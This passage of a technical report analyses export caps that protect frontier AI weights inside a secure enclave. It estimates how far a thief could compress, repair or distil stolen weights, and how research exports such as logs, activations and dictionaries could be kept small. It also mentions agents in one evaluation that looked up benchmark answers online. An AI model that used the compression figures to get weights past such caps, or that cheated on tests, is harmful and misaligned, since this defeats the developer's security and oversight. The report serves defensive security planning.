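Entropy coding can shrink the weights further without reducing accuracy, by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. If four permitted values occur with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, codes of one, two, three and three bits average 1.75 bits instead of 2. *Neural Weight Compression for Language Models* (2025) combines such codes with a small network that learns how to compress weights. It reports the strongest gains at 4 to 6 bits per weight, which would not produce the smallest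 payload.

The damage multiplies as well. Panferov and colleagues measured how large an uncompressed model would have to be to match a compressed one. They express this through the compressed format's capacity, a number between 0 and 1 written as ρ:

equivalent size = N × ρ

Panferov and colleagues found that when they combined pruning with quantization, the resulting capacity was close to the product of the capacities under each method alone. For example, if quantization alone made a model perform like one 90 percent as large, and pruning alone made it perform like one 80 percent as large, using both would make it perform like one about 72 percent as large. The rule was less accurate at 2 bits. They tested it only on models with 30 to 200 million parameters, which they trained in compressed form from the start, so it may not describe what happens when a finished frontier model is compressed.

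Results for Kimi-K2.5 are similar. Lee and colleagues report that a 4-bit version with nothing deleted kept 99.4 percent of the general score, and that also deleting half the weights reduced this to 96.1 percent. However, deleting half the experts and keeping the rest at 4 bits preserved more of the score than 2-bit quantization alone did, at nearly the same size. Lee and colleagues chose methods that end up between 2 and 3 bits, so the comparison does not show how much further a trillion-parameter model could shrink before it stopped working.

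### Repairing a model after it has left

A thief does not need a copy that runs in compressed form, so Brown and colleagues compressed the weights coarsely, using shared lists of typical groups of weights as AQLM does. They then rebuilt full-size weights and repaired the model by training it on ordinary text and on examples of instructions and answers. The table shows MMLU scores for two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models, with AQLM for comparison.

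| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | Brown and colleagues | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5 uncompressed) | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5 uncompressed) | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 | 34.0 |

Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6, and the uncompressed smaller model scored 30.9 points higher. The copy at 1.15 bits kept 95 percent of that lead, and the copy at 0.58 bits kept 74 percent. AQLM did no better than guessing at either rate.

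Brown and colleagues summarize their findings as compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but their capability tests do not support the whole range. The version with little loss on MMLU was 14 times smaller than the original. The smallest version they tested for capability in these experiments was 28 times smaller and lost 8 points. A 100-fold reduction would leave 0.16 bits per parameter, far fewer than either version used. When they estimated how long a theft would take, they assumed a 32-fold reduction, which they called extreme.

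MMLU also understates the damage, since a copy that looks almost intact on a multiple-choice exam is clearly a worse model of language. Brown and colleagues measured how well each copy predicted ordinary web text, using log loss, which rises as a model assigns lower probabilities to the words that actually follow. The loss was 3.28 for the original, 3.69 at 1.15 bits and 4.27 at 0.58 bits. On a typical token, the copy at 1.15 bits gave the correct token about two thirds of the probability that the original gave it, and the copy at 0.58 bits gave it a little over a third. Some of this difference may come from the retraining on instructions.

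The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, so it lost roughly half its lead over random weights given the same retraining. The new method was 14.5 points ahead of AQLM at this rate, but less than a point ahead at 2.26 bits and slightly behind at 3.01.

One likely reason is the retraining budget. The smaller model received 1 billion tokens and the larger one only 50 million, so the smaller model had about 90 times as many tokens per parameter. A larger budget might have repaired much more of the damage, but without that experiment, nobody can separate the effect of the budget from that of the model. A thief would have to train the reference model on about 670 billion tokens to match the tokens per parameter that Qwen2-1.5B received. A run that large would need many of the chips that the thief is assumed to lack. A much smaller run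 may be enough, but the published results do not show this.

The lowest figure, 0.1 bits per parameter for Llama-3-70B, rests only on a small squared error. This does not show that the compressed model still works, because the error also depends on how large the weights are. If every weight were around 0.01, replacing them all with zero would destroy the model but give a squared error of only 0.0001. Larger networks often have smaller weights, which could explain part of the apparent advantage of large models. The bell-curve formula also gives reason to doubt the figure. If the weights were independent draws from a bell curve, 0.1 bits per weight could remove at most 13 percent of the squared error left when every weight is replaced by the average. Real weights have more structure, but they would need much more of it to allow a nearly perfect copy at that rate.

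Tests on smaller models do not settle how small a model can be made and still work. Brown and colleagues compressed and retrained Pythia models, a family built for research. In the text, they report that quality starts to drop quickly at about 0.1 bits, but in the caption of the corresponding figure, they give 0.5 to 0.6 bits for the smallest model and describe the trend for larger ones as less clear. A developer should plan for the possibility of 0.1 bits, because the loss of a frontier model would be permanent, but should not treat it as an established result.

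### How much knowledge a parameter holds

Researchers have also measured how much information a model can store, which might show how far compression can go. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies with randomly chosen birth dates, employers and other facts. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to answer questions about them. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times.

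In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random sequences and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the storage for each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra space held no additional data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits. However, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 bits in a similar test with a different setup. These numbers depend on the model, the training and the type of data.

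If a model is full, the counting argument limits how much any compression method can preserve. Suppose the reference model stores 2 bits of unguessable facts per parameter, or 250 gigabytes in total. A payload of 72.5 gigabytes, or 0.58 bits per parameter, could then carry at most 29 percent of those facts. A payload of 0.1 bits per parameter could carry at most 5 percent.

Even 4 bits per parameter can be too few to preserve everything a model has learned. When Allen-Zhu and Li quantized their finished models to 8 bits, the models lost no knowledge, but at 4 bits their knowledge capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. They used GPTQ, and newer methods or training at 4 bits may do better. A model can lose many rarely mentioned facts without a large drop in its score on an exam about well-known subjects. This could help explain why Qwen2-1.5B kept most of its MMLU score at 1.15 bits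 per parameter while its predictions of web text became much worse.

A developer cannot assume, though, that a thief must take at least 2 bits per parameter. The thief can leave out many facts and recover them from books and websites, either by retraining the model or by letting it search. Real training data also differs from the data in the experiments, because much of it is repetitive or contains little worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the training text was junk, the model's capacity for useful facts could fall by a factor of 20. A frontier model may therefore hold much less unguessable knowledge than its size permits.

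Most importantly, the capacity estimates are about facts, and nobody has measured how many bits a model needs for skills such as writing software or finding security flaws. The methods that Allen-Zhu and Li, and Morris and colleagues, used for random facts cannot show this. The estimates imply that a copy well below 1 bit per parameter would probably know less than the original, but it might still be useful to someone who wants one dangerous skill.

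### Training a smaller model inside the enclave

An intruder who controls the machines could train a smaller model to imitate the large one, a process called distillation, and try to export the smaller model instead of a compressed copy of the original weights. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. With 10 gigabytes of exports, the safety margin for that model would be 1, compared with 50 for the full reference model at 4 bits.

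It is much less clear what such a model could do. Brown and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, write that models distilled through questions and answers alone typically perform significantly worse than the original. Inside the enclave, the smaller model could also learn from the original's activations and from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, so the result might be better. But to be worth stealing, it would have to outperform the best free models, including Kimi K3, which is 140 times larger. A small model is unlikely to do that across all skills, but it might in a single skill, or it might be valuable because it is cheap to run.

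Distillation also needs a lot of computing power. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, using the common estimate of six per parameter per token. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, 1,000 chips would need about three and a half days, not counting the computing needed to run the original model. A developer that monitors how its chips are used should notice a job that large. Adapting an existing public model of the same size on 10 billion tokens would take a hundredth of the computing power, which is closer to an ordinary research job. An export cap therefore protects against distillation only if it is much smaller than 10 gigabytes, or if the developer also controls what people can train inside the environment.

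### Making weights harder to compress

If compression weakens the cap, a developer could try to train weights that are harder to compress. Compression works partly because neurons in the same layer have related weights, so some weights help predict others. Brown and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty for such relationships. When compressed to the same numerical error, the resulting weights took 3 to 10 percent more space. The effect was noisy, though more consistent at low bit rates.

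For the reference model at 0.58 bits per parameter, this would increase the payload from 72.5 gigabytes to between 75 and 80. With 10 gigabytes of exports, the safety margin would rise from 7.25 to at most 8. Reducing exports from 10 gigabytes to 9 would raise the margin by about as much. Brown and colleagues also measured the gain by squared error, not by testing copies that a thief had compressed and repaired, so some of the gain might disappear in practice.

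It may be possible to make models more resistant to compression, but developers have reasons to want models that compress easily. Smaller models cost less to run, and companies and universities are working hard to make models smaller.

### Payloads for the reference model

The table applies the published bit rates to the reference model's trillion parameters. The mixture-of-experts rates cover only the expert weights. Developers often keep the other parts at higher precision, so real files would be somewhat larger. "Demonstrated" means someone tested a working model of about this size or larger, which may have lost some capabilities.

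| Payload | Bits per parameter | Size | Safety margin after 10 GB of exports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 2 TB | 200 | Common storage format |
| Trained for 4-bit weights | 4 | 500 GB | 50 | Demonstrated in released models |
| Half the weights in each expert deleted, the rest at 4 bits | 2.75 | 344 GB | 34 | Demonstrated; kept 96% of general and 91% of reasoning scores |
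| Half the experts deleted, the rest at 4 bits | 2.25 | 281 GB | 28 | Demonstrated; kept 98% of general scores |
| 2-bit quantization | 2.13 | 266 GB | 27 | Demonstrated; kept 94% of general scores |
| Coarse compression, then retraining | 1.15 | 144 GB | 14 | Extrapolated from a model with 1.5 billion parameters |
| Coarser compression, then retraining | 0.58 | 72.5 GB | 7.25 | Extrapolated from the same model, with a clear loss of quality |
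| Extreme compression | 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 1.25 | Extrapolated from numerical error in a model with 70 billion parameters |
| Distilled model with 20 billion parameters | 4 (per parameter of the smaller model) | 10 GB | 1 | Hypothetical; capability unknown |

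## How much data legitimate research exports

Whether researchers can work within an export cap depends mostly on what they need to take out. Scores, charts and statistics take up kilobytes or a few megabytes, while the transcripts of a large evaluation can take up gigabytes. The activations that interpretability researchers record can easily take up more space than the model itself, so this data has to stay inside the environment under any useful cap. These estimates are based on a few public releases and arithmetic, not a systematic survey of what researchers export.

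### Scores, charts and statistics

The main result of most evaluations is a set of scores. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), its data cover 29,923 attempts by 54 models, and each attempt counts as either a success or a failure. Each outcome can be recorded in one bit, so all of them would fit in less than 4 kilobytes. A spreadsheet that also lists the model, task and settings for each attempt, at 100 bytes per row, would take up about 3 megabytes. A chart saved as an image is typically around 100 kilobytes.

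Some interpretability results are just as small. Suppose each layer of the reference model produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, for every token, each stored in 2 bytes. A linear probe is a detector that multiplies the activations by a list of weights and adds up the results, for example to tell whether the model is processing a question about chemistry. It needs one weight for each activation, so it takes up about 33 kilobytes. A steering vector, which researchers add to the activations to change the model's behavior, is the same size. A project could export a thousand probes in 33 megabytes.

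### Evaluation transcripts

Scores alone can be misleading, so evaluators also read transcripts of what the model did. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the logs for suspicious behavior. They found problems that the scores did not reveal. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card. One scaffold (the software that gives a model its prompts and tools) contained examples from the benchmark, which the researchers discovered only after finishing the evaluations, so they had to discard the results from that scaffold.

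Kapoor and colleagues published all of their logs, which contain more than 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt. At roughly 4 bytes of text per token, the logs come to 10 gigabytes before compression, so one study of this size would use up a developer's 10-gigabyte cap.

Single benchmark runs are much smaller. An earlier repository from the same project, *agent-evals/results*, holds compressed files from eleven runs that total about 1.1 gigabytes. Five runs of AgentHarm, which tests whether agents go along with harmful requests, take up 7 to 14 megabytes each. Five runs of GAIA, which combines web searches with reasoning, take up 109 to 296 megabytes each, and one run of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes up 83 megabytes. Individual researchers also produce logs on this scale. *agentbake-traces*, published by zzh237, holds about 4,900 files of agent logs that total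 about 6.2 gigabytes.

Agent logs grow so large partly because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The finished conversation is 50,000 tokens long and is enough to show what the agent did, but a log that records every call in full contains 1,275,000 tokens, since the first step appears in it 50 times.

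### Raw activations

The amount of space that activations take up is easy to calculate:

size = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

For one layer of the reference model, this is 1 × 1 × 16,384 × 2, or about 33 kilobytes per token. A token is about 4 bytes of text, so the activations from a single layer take roughly 8,000 times as much space as the text that produced them. One million tokens, about ten long novels, produce 33 gigabytes. Just under 4 million tokens produce 125 gigabytes, the size of the whole reference model at 1 bit per parameter.

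Researchers often record more than one layer. If the reference model has 100 layers, recording all of them takes 3.3 megabytes per token, so a 10,000-token conversation takes 33 gigabytes. Some studies also record activations at several places within each layer, which multiplies the total.

Published studies show how much data researchers use. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 50,000 activations to calibrate its tests and up to 100,000 more to run them. One activation is the full set of numbers for one token at one layer. At the reference model's width, these activations would take up to 4.9 gigabytes. Training an interpretability tool takes far more data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used activations for up to 500 million tokens from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has a width of 2,304. At 2 bytes per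 number, they would take up to 2.3 terabytes. That is more than the uncompressed weights of the reference model, which has a trillion parameters, even though Gemma 2 2B has fewer than 3 billion.

### Feature dictionaries

Both studies concern sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break activations into parts that people can understand. A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents many concepts as overlapping patterns across thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of these patterns, called features, and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. For example, it might represent the activation for the word "Paris" as a strong "capital city" feature plus a weaker "France" feature.

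Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The first step multiplies x by a table of weights, W_enc, to measure how strongly each feature is present, and the function σ sets weak values to zero. The second step adds up the remaining features' patterns, stored in W_dec, to get x̂, an approximation of x. The b terms are small corrections. Training adjusts the tables to bring x̂ close to x with as few active features as possible.

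Each table contains one number for every combination of a feature and a position in the activation, so the size of a dictionary is:

size = 2 × features × width × bytes per number

A dictionary with 65,536 features for the reference model takes up 2 × 65,536 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 4.3 gigabytes. Two would nearly fill a 10-gigabyte cap. Alibaba's Qwen team has released dictionaries with this many features for one of its 8-billion-parameter models, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, and other teams have trained dictionaries with a million.

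The activations used to train Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, took up at least 5,000 times as much space as the dictionaries themselves. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk. The dictionaries have hundreds of billions of parameters in total, which would take up less than 4 terabytes even at 4 bytes each. For one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes at 4 bytes per number, close to the 104 tebibytes that the formula gives for that model's width of 3,584.

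For the larger successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training tools with more than 1 trillion parameters in total to study models with at most 27 billion parameters. These tools have more parameters than the reference model, so a similar release for a frontier model could not leave under any cap that protects the weights. A single set of tools for the reference model, with one dictionary of 65,536 features at three places in each of 100 layers, would take up 1.3 terabytes.

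Newer kinds of dictionary can be even larger. A transcoder predicts the output of one part of a layer from that part's input, and a cross-layer transcoder does this for many layers at once. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper that the number of parameters in such multi-layer tools grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the reference model, a cross-layer transcoder with 524,288 features spread evenly over 100 layers would take up about 885 gigabytes, because each feature needs a separate pattern for every layer it can affect. The model's own weights take up only 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

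The table compares these exports with a 10-gigabyte cap. The activation and dictionary sizes assume the reference model's width of 16,384 and 2 bytes per number.

| Export | Approximate size | How many fit in 10 GB | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 33 KB | 300,000 | Calculated |
| Spreadsheet of 29,923 results | 3 MB | 3,300 | Calculated, at 100 bytes per row |
| Compressed logs of one benchmark run | 7 to 296 MB | 30 to 1,400 | Files in *agent-evals/results* |
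| Dictionary with 65,536 features | 4.3 GB | 2 | Calculated |
| Full logs of 21,730 agent attempts | 10 GB | 1 | Token count from Kapoor and colleagues, at 4 bytes per token |
| Activations from one layer, 1 million tokens | 33 GB | 0 | Calculated |
| Activations from one layer, 4 billion tokens | 131 TB | 0 | Calculated, using the smallest training set in Lieberum and colleagues |

### Running experiments beside the weights

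Researchers can study activations without exporting them if they send their experiments to the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools for doing this. Researchers write experiments on a laptop using NNsight, a programming library. It turns the code into a list of operations and sends the list to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large open models loaded on its own machines. NDIF carries out the operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher marked with the command "save".

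This saves a lot of traffic in activation patching, a common experiment in which researchers copy part of the activations from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. Suppose a researcher does this for 32 prompts of 20 tokens at one layer of the reference model. If the researcher's own computer makes the change, it has to receive 21 megabytes of activations. If the server makes the change and calculates its effect, it can return 32 numbers, or 64 bytes. Repeating the experiment at all 100 layers would export 2.1 gigabytes if the researcher's computer makes the changes and 6.4 kilobytes if the server does.

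Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, an earlier system that sends activations to the user's computer and back. The two ran a model about equally fast, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed the activations. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to keep activations on the server, even if security does not concern them. They have a similar reason to train dictionaries there. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gibibyte of activations per second to train a single dictionary on Gemma 2 9B at full speed, about a thousand times what a line limited to one megabyte per second can carry.

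The approach is already spreading. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European computing cluster compatible with NDIF. Anthropic built Garçon, an internal system that lets its researchers inspect large models on a remote cluster. NDIF offers only open models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could use the same design for secret models, and encourage them to do so.

These tools reduce exports only if researchers use them carefully, because the researcher decides what to save. In one of the paper's examples, an experiment changes three neurons in a Llama model so that it completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The code saves the model's entire output, a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens at every position in the prompt, and then picks the highest score on the researcher's computer. At 2 bytes per score, this exports more than a megabyte to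 deliver one word. Picking the highest score on the server would have reduced the export to a few bytes. The difference hardly matters for an open model, but an enclave would need its own size limit on what each experiment returns.

### What has to leave and what leaves by habit

Many research habits come from work on small models, where nobody tracks how much data researchers export. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU. Laboratories can usually run such models on their own computers, so saving every activation requires only disk space. The survey did not measure how much data researchers moved or needed to move.

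Researchers need to export their conclusions, the numbers that support them and enough examples for readers to check the interpretation. They do not need to export the intermediate data behind those numbers, as long as they can return to it. Much of what they publish is for convenience. For example, Google's *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res* repository offers six versions of one dictionary with 131,000 features, so that users can choose how many features are active for an average token (from 21 to 785). At the reference model's width, each version would take up 8.6 gigabytes and all six would take up 52. A paper about 200 of those features would need only their patterns and the weights that detect them, which would take up 13 megabytes.

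A budget of 500 megabytes per project, a twentieth of a 10-gigabyte cap, is enough for all of a project's scores and charts, thousands of probes, and the logs of at least one benchmark run. It is also enough for a dictionary of about 7,600 features, or for the activations of about 15,000 tokens at one layer. The cap would rule out:

- training a feature dictionary outside the enclave, which requires terabytes of activations
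- releasing full-size dictionaries, or a set that covers every layer
- publishing a collection of activations for other researchers to analyze
- releasing the complete logs of a large agent evaluation
- taking home a retrained copy of the model

Under the stricter cap of 1.25 gigabytes, which accounts for better compression, each of the twenty projects would get 62.5 megabytes. A project could still export the compressed logs of an AgentHarm run, but not those of any of the GAIA runs. Compressing text and shrinking exports in other ways would help, but raw activations would still be too large to export.

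This burden would fall mostly on people outside the enclave. Researchers inside can train dictionaries and read full transcripts, but those who rely on published data cannot. Kapoor and colleagues released their logs to encourage further research. Lieberum and colleagues released their dictionaries partly because many earlier ones were trained on proprietary models, which made that work harder to build on. Outsiders already lack most such material for closed models, so a cap would mainly prolong an existing problem. Demand for dictionaries may also change. Google DeepMind's team has given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and similar tools, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

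### When researchers cannot name their outputs in advance

Researchers could object that these estimates assume they know what they are looking for. In exploratory work, they often learn which data matters only after looking at a lot of it. If Kapoor and colleagues had decided at the start to keep only scores, they would have published invalid results for the faulty scaffold. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations partly because they did not know in advance which training settings they would want, and they found it useful to be able to retrain dictionaries at will. They also calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

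However, researchers in both examples need to keep data, but not necessarily to export it. Kapoor and colleagues searched their logs with a language model, which could run just as well inside an enclave. A developer could store activations next to the model and let researchers return to them whenever they have a new idea. A cap also doesn't restrict what researchers bring in, so they can use their own software and test questions, and it doesn't require them to describe their exports beforehand. The objection therefore applies mainly to developers that require a list of files before the work starts, a rule that would add nothing to the mathematical guarantee.

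Temporary access is a more serious problem. Embedded evaluators may stay for only a few weeks or months, but questions about a study often come up after publication. Evaluators who have left the enclave can then check only the data they took with them, so they have a reason to export as much as they can before they leave, even if they will never use most of it. A developer could reduce that pressure by keeping the data after a visit and letting evaluators run further experiments on it. Storage might be expensive, since the activations for training one dictionary on the reference model would fill at least 131 terabytes, but transcripts and code are much cheaper to keep. The evaluators would also have to trust the developer not to delete or alter the data, which is awkward because their job is to check that developer's claims.

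## Making legitimate exports smaller

An export cap has to be at least as large as the exports that legitimate work requires, so a developer that shrinks those exports can lower the cap. Halving the exports doubles the safety margin. If work that now requires 10 gigabytes of exports needed only 1 gigabyte, the margin for the reference model at 4 bits per parameter would rise from 50 to 500.

The same compression tools would help a thief much less, because weights, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, are generally harder to compress than text, which is full of predictable wording. The developer does not have to trust the compression software, because the cap counts bits after compression. If an intruder tampers with the software, honest exports may grow and reach the cap sooner, but the total exported still cannot exceed the cap.

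### Coding text with a shared weak model

Arithmetic coding stores text in fewer bits by using a model that predicts each next word. In the Redwood Research proposal, Greenblatt puts the same weak language model inside and outside the protected data center. It could be a public model, or an old one whose loss the developer could tolerate. The strong model writes an answer inside, and a program encodes the answer using the weak model's predictions. A program outside makes the same predictions and uses them to recover the exact text.

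A word to which the weak model gives a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, a word with a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and a nearly certain word costs almost nothing. For a whole text:

bits = sum of log2(1 / probability of each word, given the words before it)

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the strong model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The weak model can use the question in its predictions, because the question came from outside. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

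| Word | Probability under the weak model | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| capital | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Australia | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Canberra | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| (full stop) | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The sentence takes about 2.6 bits, compared with 296 bits as plain text. Most of those bits are needed for "Canberra", because the weak model assigns a higher probability to Sydney. The export therefore consists mainly of information that is in the strong model but not in the weak one.

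To encode the sentence, the program starts with the range from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first word a slice as wide as its probability. "The" gets a slice 0.8 wide. The program then divides that slice among the possible second words, and repeats this for each remaining word. The final slice is 0.164 wide, and any number inside it identifies the whole sentence. Writing down such a number takes three or four binary digits. The decoder divides the range in the same way and, at each step, picks the word whose slice contains the number. The program rounds up to whole bits only once per message, so rounding hardly affects the encoded size of long texts.

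Chat services usually choose each word partly at random, and these random choices take more data to encode because no model can predict them. Greenblatt suggests that the outside computer send a random seed with the question, so that both sides know how those choices will be made. He was not sure which coding scheme would then work best. He also suggests training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and training the strong model to give short answers that the weak model can easily predict, as long as their quality doesn't drop.

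Users also expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it, which takes many small messages. Greenblatt would put ten tokens from each of 128 conversations into a single message. At the rate he hopes for, 0.1 bits per token, the message would contain 128 bits of text and a label of 8 or 16 bits. Ordinary internet headers add at least 320 bits, so he assumes the developer would write its own network protocol.

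### How far text has been compressed

Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for Greenblatt's post, using pairs of Pythia models. He trained the larger model of each pair on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and trained the smaller one to imitate the larger one's answers. Encoding new answers from the larger model with the smaller one would take less than 1 bit per token, and fewer bits when both models were larger. Greenblatt thought this approach was unlikely to get below 0.1 bits per token without further measures, such as training the large model to be predictable. The test was fairly easy because the larger model always chose its most likely next token, which left no random choices to encode.

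Rinberg and colleagues compressed real conversations between people and chatbots. They report a compression ratio, which is the compressed size divided by the size if every token took the same number of bits (about 15 for the model they used). Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, reached a ratio of 0.18. The researchers then sorted the conversations by topic and trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the model, for each of ten topics. The matching adapter lowered the ratio to 0.09, or about 1.4 bits per token. Choosing the adapter automatically from the user's question gave 0.10. Ordinary compression programs such as gzip gave 0.36 to 0.49 on a similar set of conversations.

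The gain depends on the kind of text. Conversations about code improved from 0.28 to 0.10, but Wikipedia articles improved only from 0.176 to 0.148, probably because they are full of names, dates and technical terms that are hard to predict.

Even at 1.4 bits per token, the 10 gigabytes of agent logs from Kapoor and colleagues' study would shrink to about 440 megabytes, which would fit within a research enclave's 500-megabyte budget for one project. Rinberg and colleagues did not test agent logs, but these could compress better than chats because they often repeat earlier steps word for word, and repeated text is easy to predict.

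The main technical difficulty is that both sides must compute exactly the same probabilities. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the same chip can round differently when it handles more requests at once. A single mismatch can garble the rest of a message. Rinberg and colleagues tested a correction method called PMATIC on 90 transcripts. It needed 0.75 bits per token, when the theoretical minimum was 0.45. The extra 0.30 bits is three times Greenblatt's entire target. A developer could avoid most of this overhead by running identical hardware and software on both sides.

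### Shorter answers and yes/no answers

If the exact wording does not matter, a model can shorten its answer before encoding it. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus solve 90 competition mathematics problems. The solutions had a compression ratio of 0.073, and choosing the most compressible of ten attempts lowered the ratio to 0.063. Asking Opus to rewrite each solution as succinctly as possible lowered the ratio to 0.039, and choosing among ten rewrites lowered it to 0.034.

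The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but their compressed size only halved. Rewriting mostly removes stock phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which take very few bits to encode. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. Rinberg and colleagues did not test whether readers found the short versions as clear as the originals. Evaluators often can't use a shortened transcript, because they need the model's exact words as evidence.

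The question-asking protocol shrinks exports the most. In it, Claude Haiku drafts an answer and asks Opus ten yes/no questions about it. Haiku would run outside the enclave, so only Opus's ten yes/no replies would have to leave. The questions can enter freely because the cap applies only to exports. Alternatively, a copy of Haiku inside the enclave can work out what the questions will be. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a developer could let its most capable model communicate only in this way, while a weaker model writes the text that users see.

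The results don't yet support that design. Much of the improvement came from Haiku questioning itself, and in 31 percent of the problems Haiku recovered, Opus had answered yes to every question. The highest recovery rate, 72 percent of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, comes from a set of only 12 problems. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought small and inconsistent gains. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, recovery rose from 38 to 52 percent on programming tasks and from 8 to 13 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, which suggests that Haiku often fails to ask about its mistake. In a real deployment, however, questions written by Opus would have to leave the enclave too.

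The paper is also unclear about how much help Opus had. Its main text states that Opus saw the correct answers, but an appendix states that the main results relied on Opus's own solutions. This matters because a real service has no answer key. In a variant where Opus clearly had to rely on its own solutions, average recovery across eight benchmarks fell from 26.6 to 22.0 percent, including problems that Opus could not solve. Haiku answering its own questions reached 21.9 percent in the same variant, so Opus added almost nothing. Another model could also stop the exchange early in that variant, which may explain part of the drop. All the benchmarks had answers that a program could check, and nobody has tested the protocol on open-ended writing such as advice or summaries.

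### Keeping more of the work inside

Leaving text inside the enclave reduces exports more than compressing it does. An evaluator who wants to know how often agents cheated can have a model search the logs there and export only yes/no labels. Twenty labels for each of the 21,730 attempts in Kapoor and colleagues' study would take up 54 kilobytes, about one eight-thousandth of the size of the compressed logs. The evaluator could then export in full the few dozen transcripts that matter. Activations, which text compression does not help with, have to stay inside.

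Models also generate a lot of text that users never need to see. Suppose a model drafts ten answers to a question, each with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 500 tokens of final text, and a program picks the best. Only 500 of the 55,000 generated tokens have to leave. Greenblatt recommends storing the rest inside the enclave and having another AI system monitor it. This works better for customers than for evaluators, who often need the reasoning to find out why a model misbehaved and would have to read it inside. It also reduces exports less when an agent uses tools outside the enclave, because every web request it sends is an export.

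Images are a bigger problem than text because their files are larger. Sundar Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, reported in *I/O 2026* that people had generated more than 50 billion images with the company's Nano Banana models. At an assumed 1 megabyte each, those images would total more than 50 petabytes. Brown and colleagues propose keeping the language model on separate servers from the machines that combine text with other media and send the result to users, and limiting the traffic between the two. The language model would then need to send out only text, such as a description for an image generator to follow. This limit would not protect the image generator's weights.

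Developers' own staff can be heavy users too. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI*, Altman said in June 2026 that the biggest user at OpenAI went through about 100 billion tokens a month. If a tenth of those tokens were output, and all of that output left the enclave at 1.4 bits per token, this person would export 1.75 gigabytes a month and use up a 10-gigabyte cap in less than six months.

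In Greenblatt's design, these users would work in the intermediate zone next to the model. What they generate would count against the outer cap only if they sent it out of the zone. He also suggests subsidies to encourage outside customers with heavy workloads to move their computing there. This saves bandwidth, but every person and machine added to the zone is another possible route out.

### Whether a lifetime cap can cover a public service

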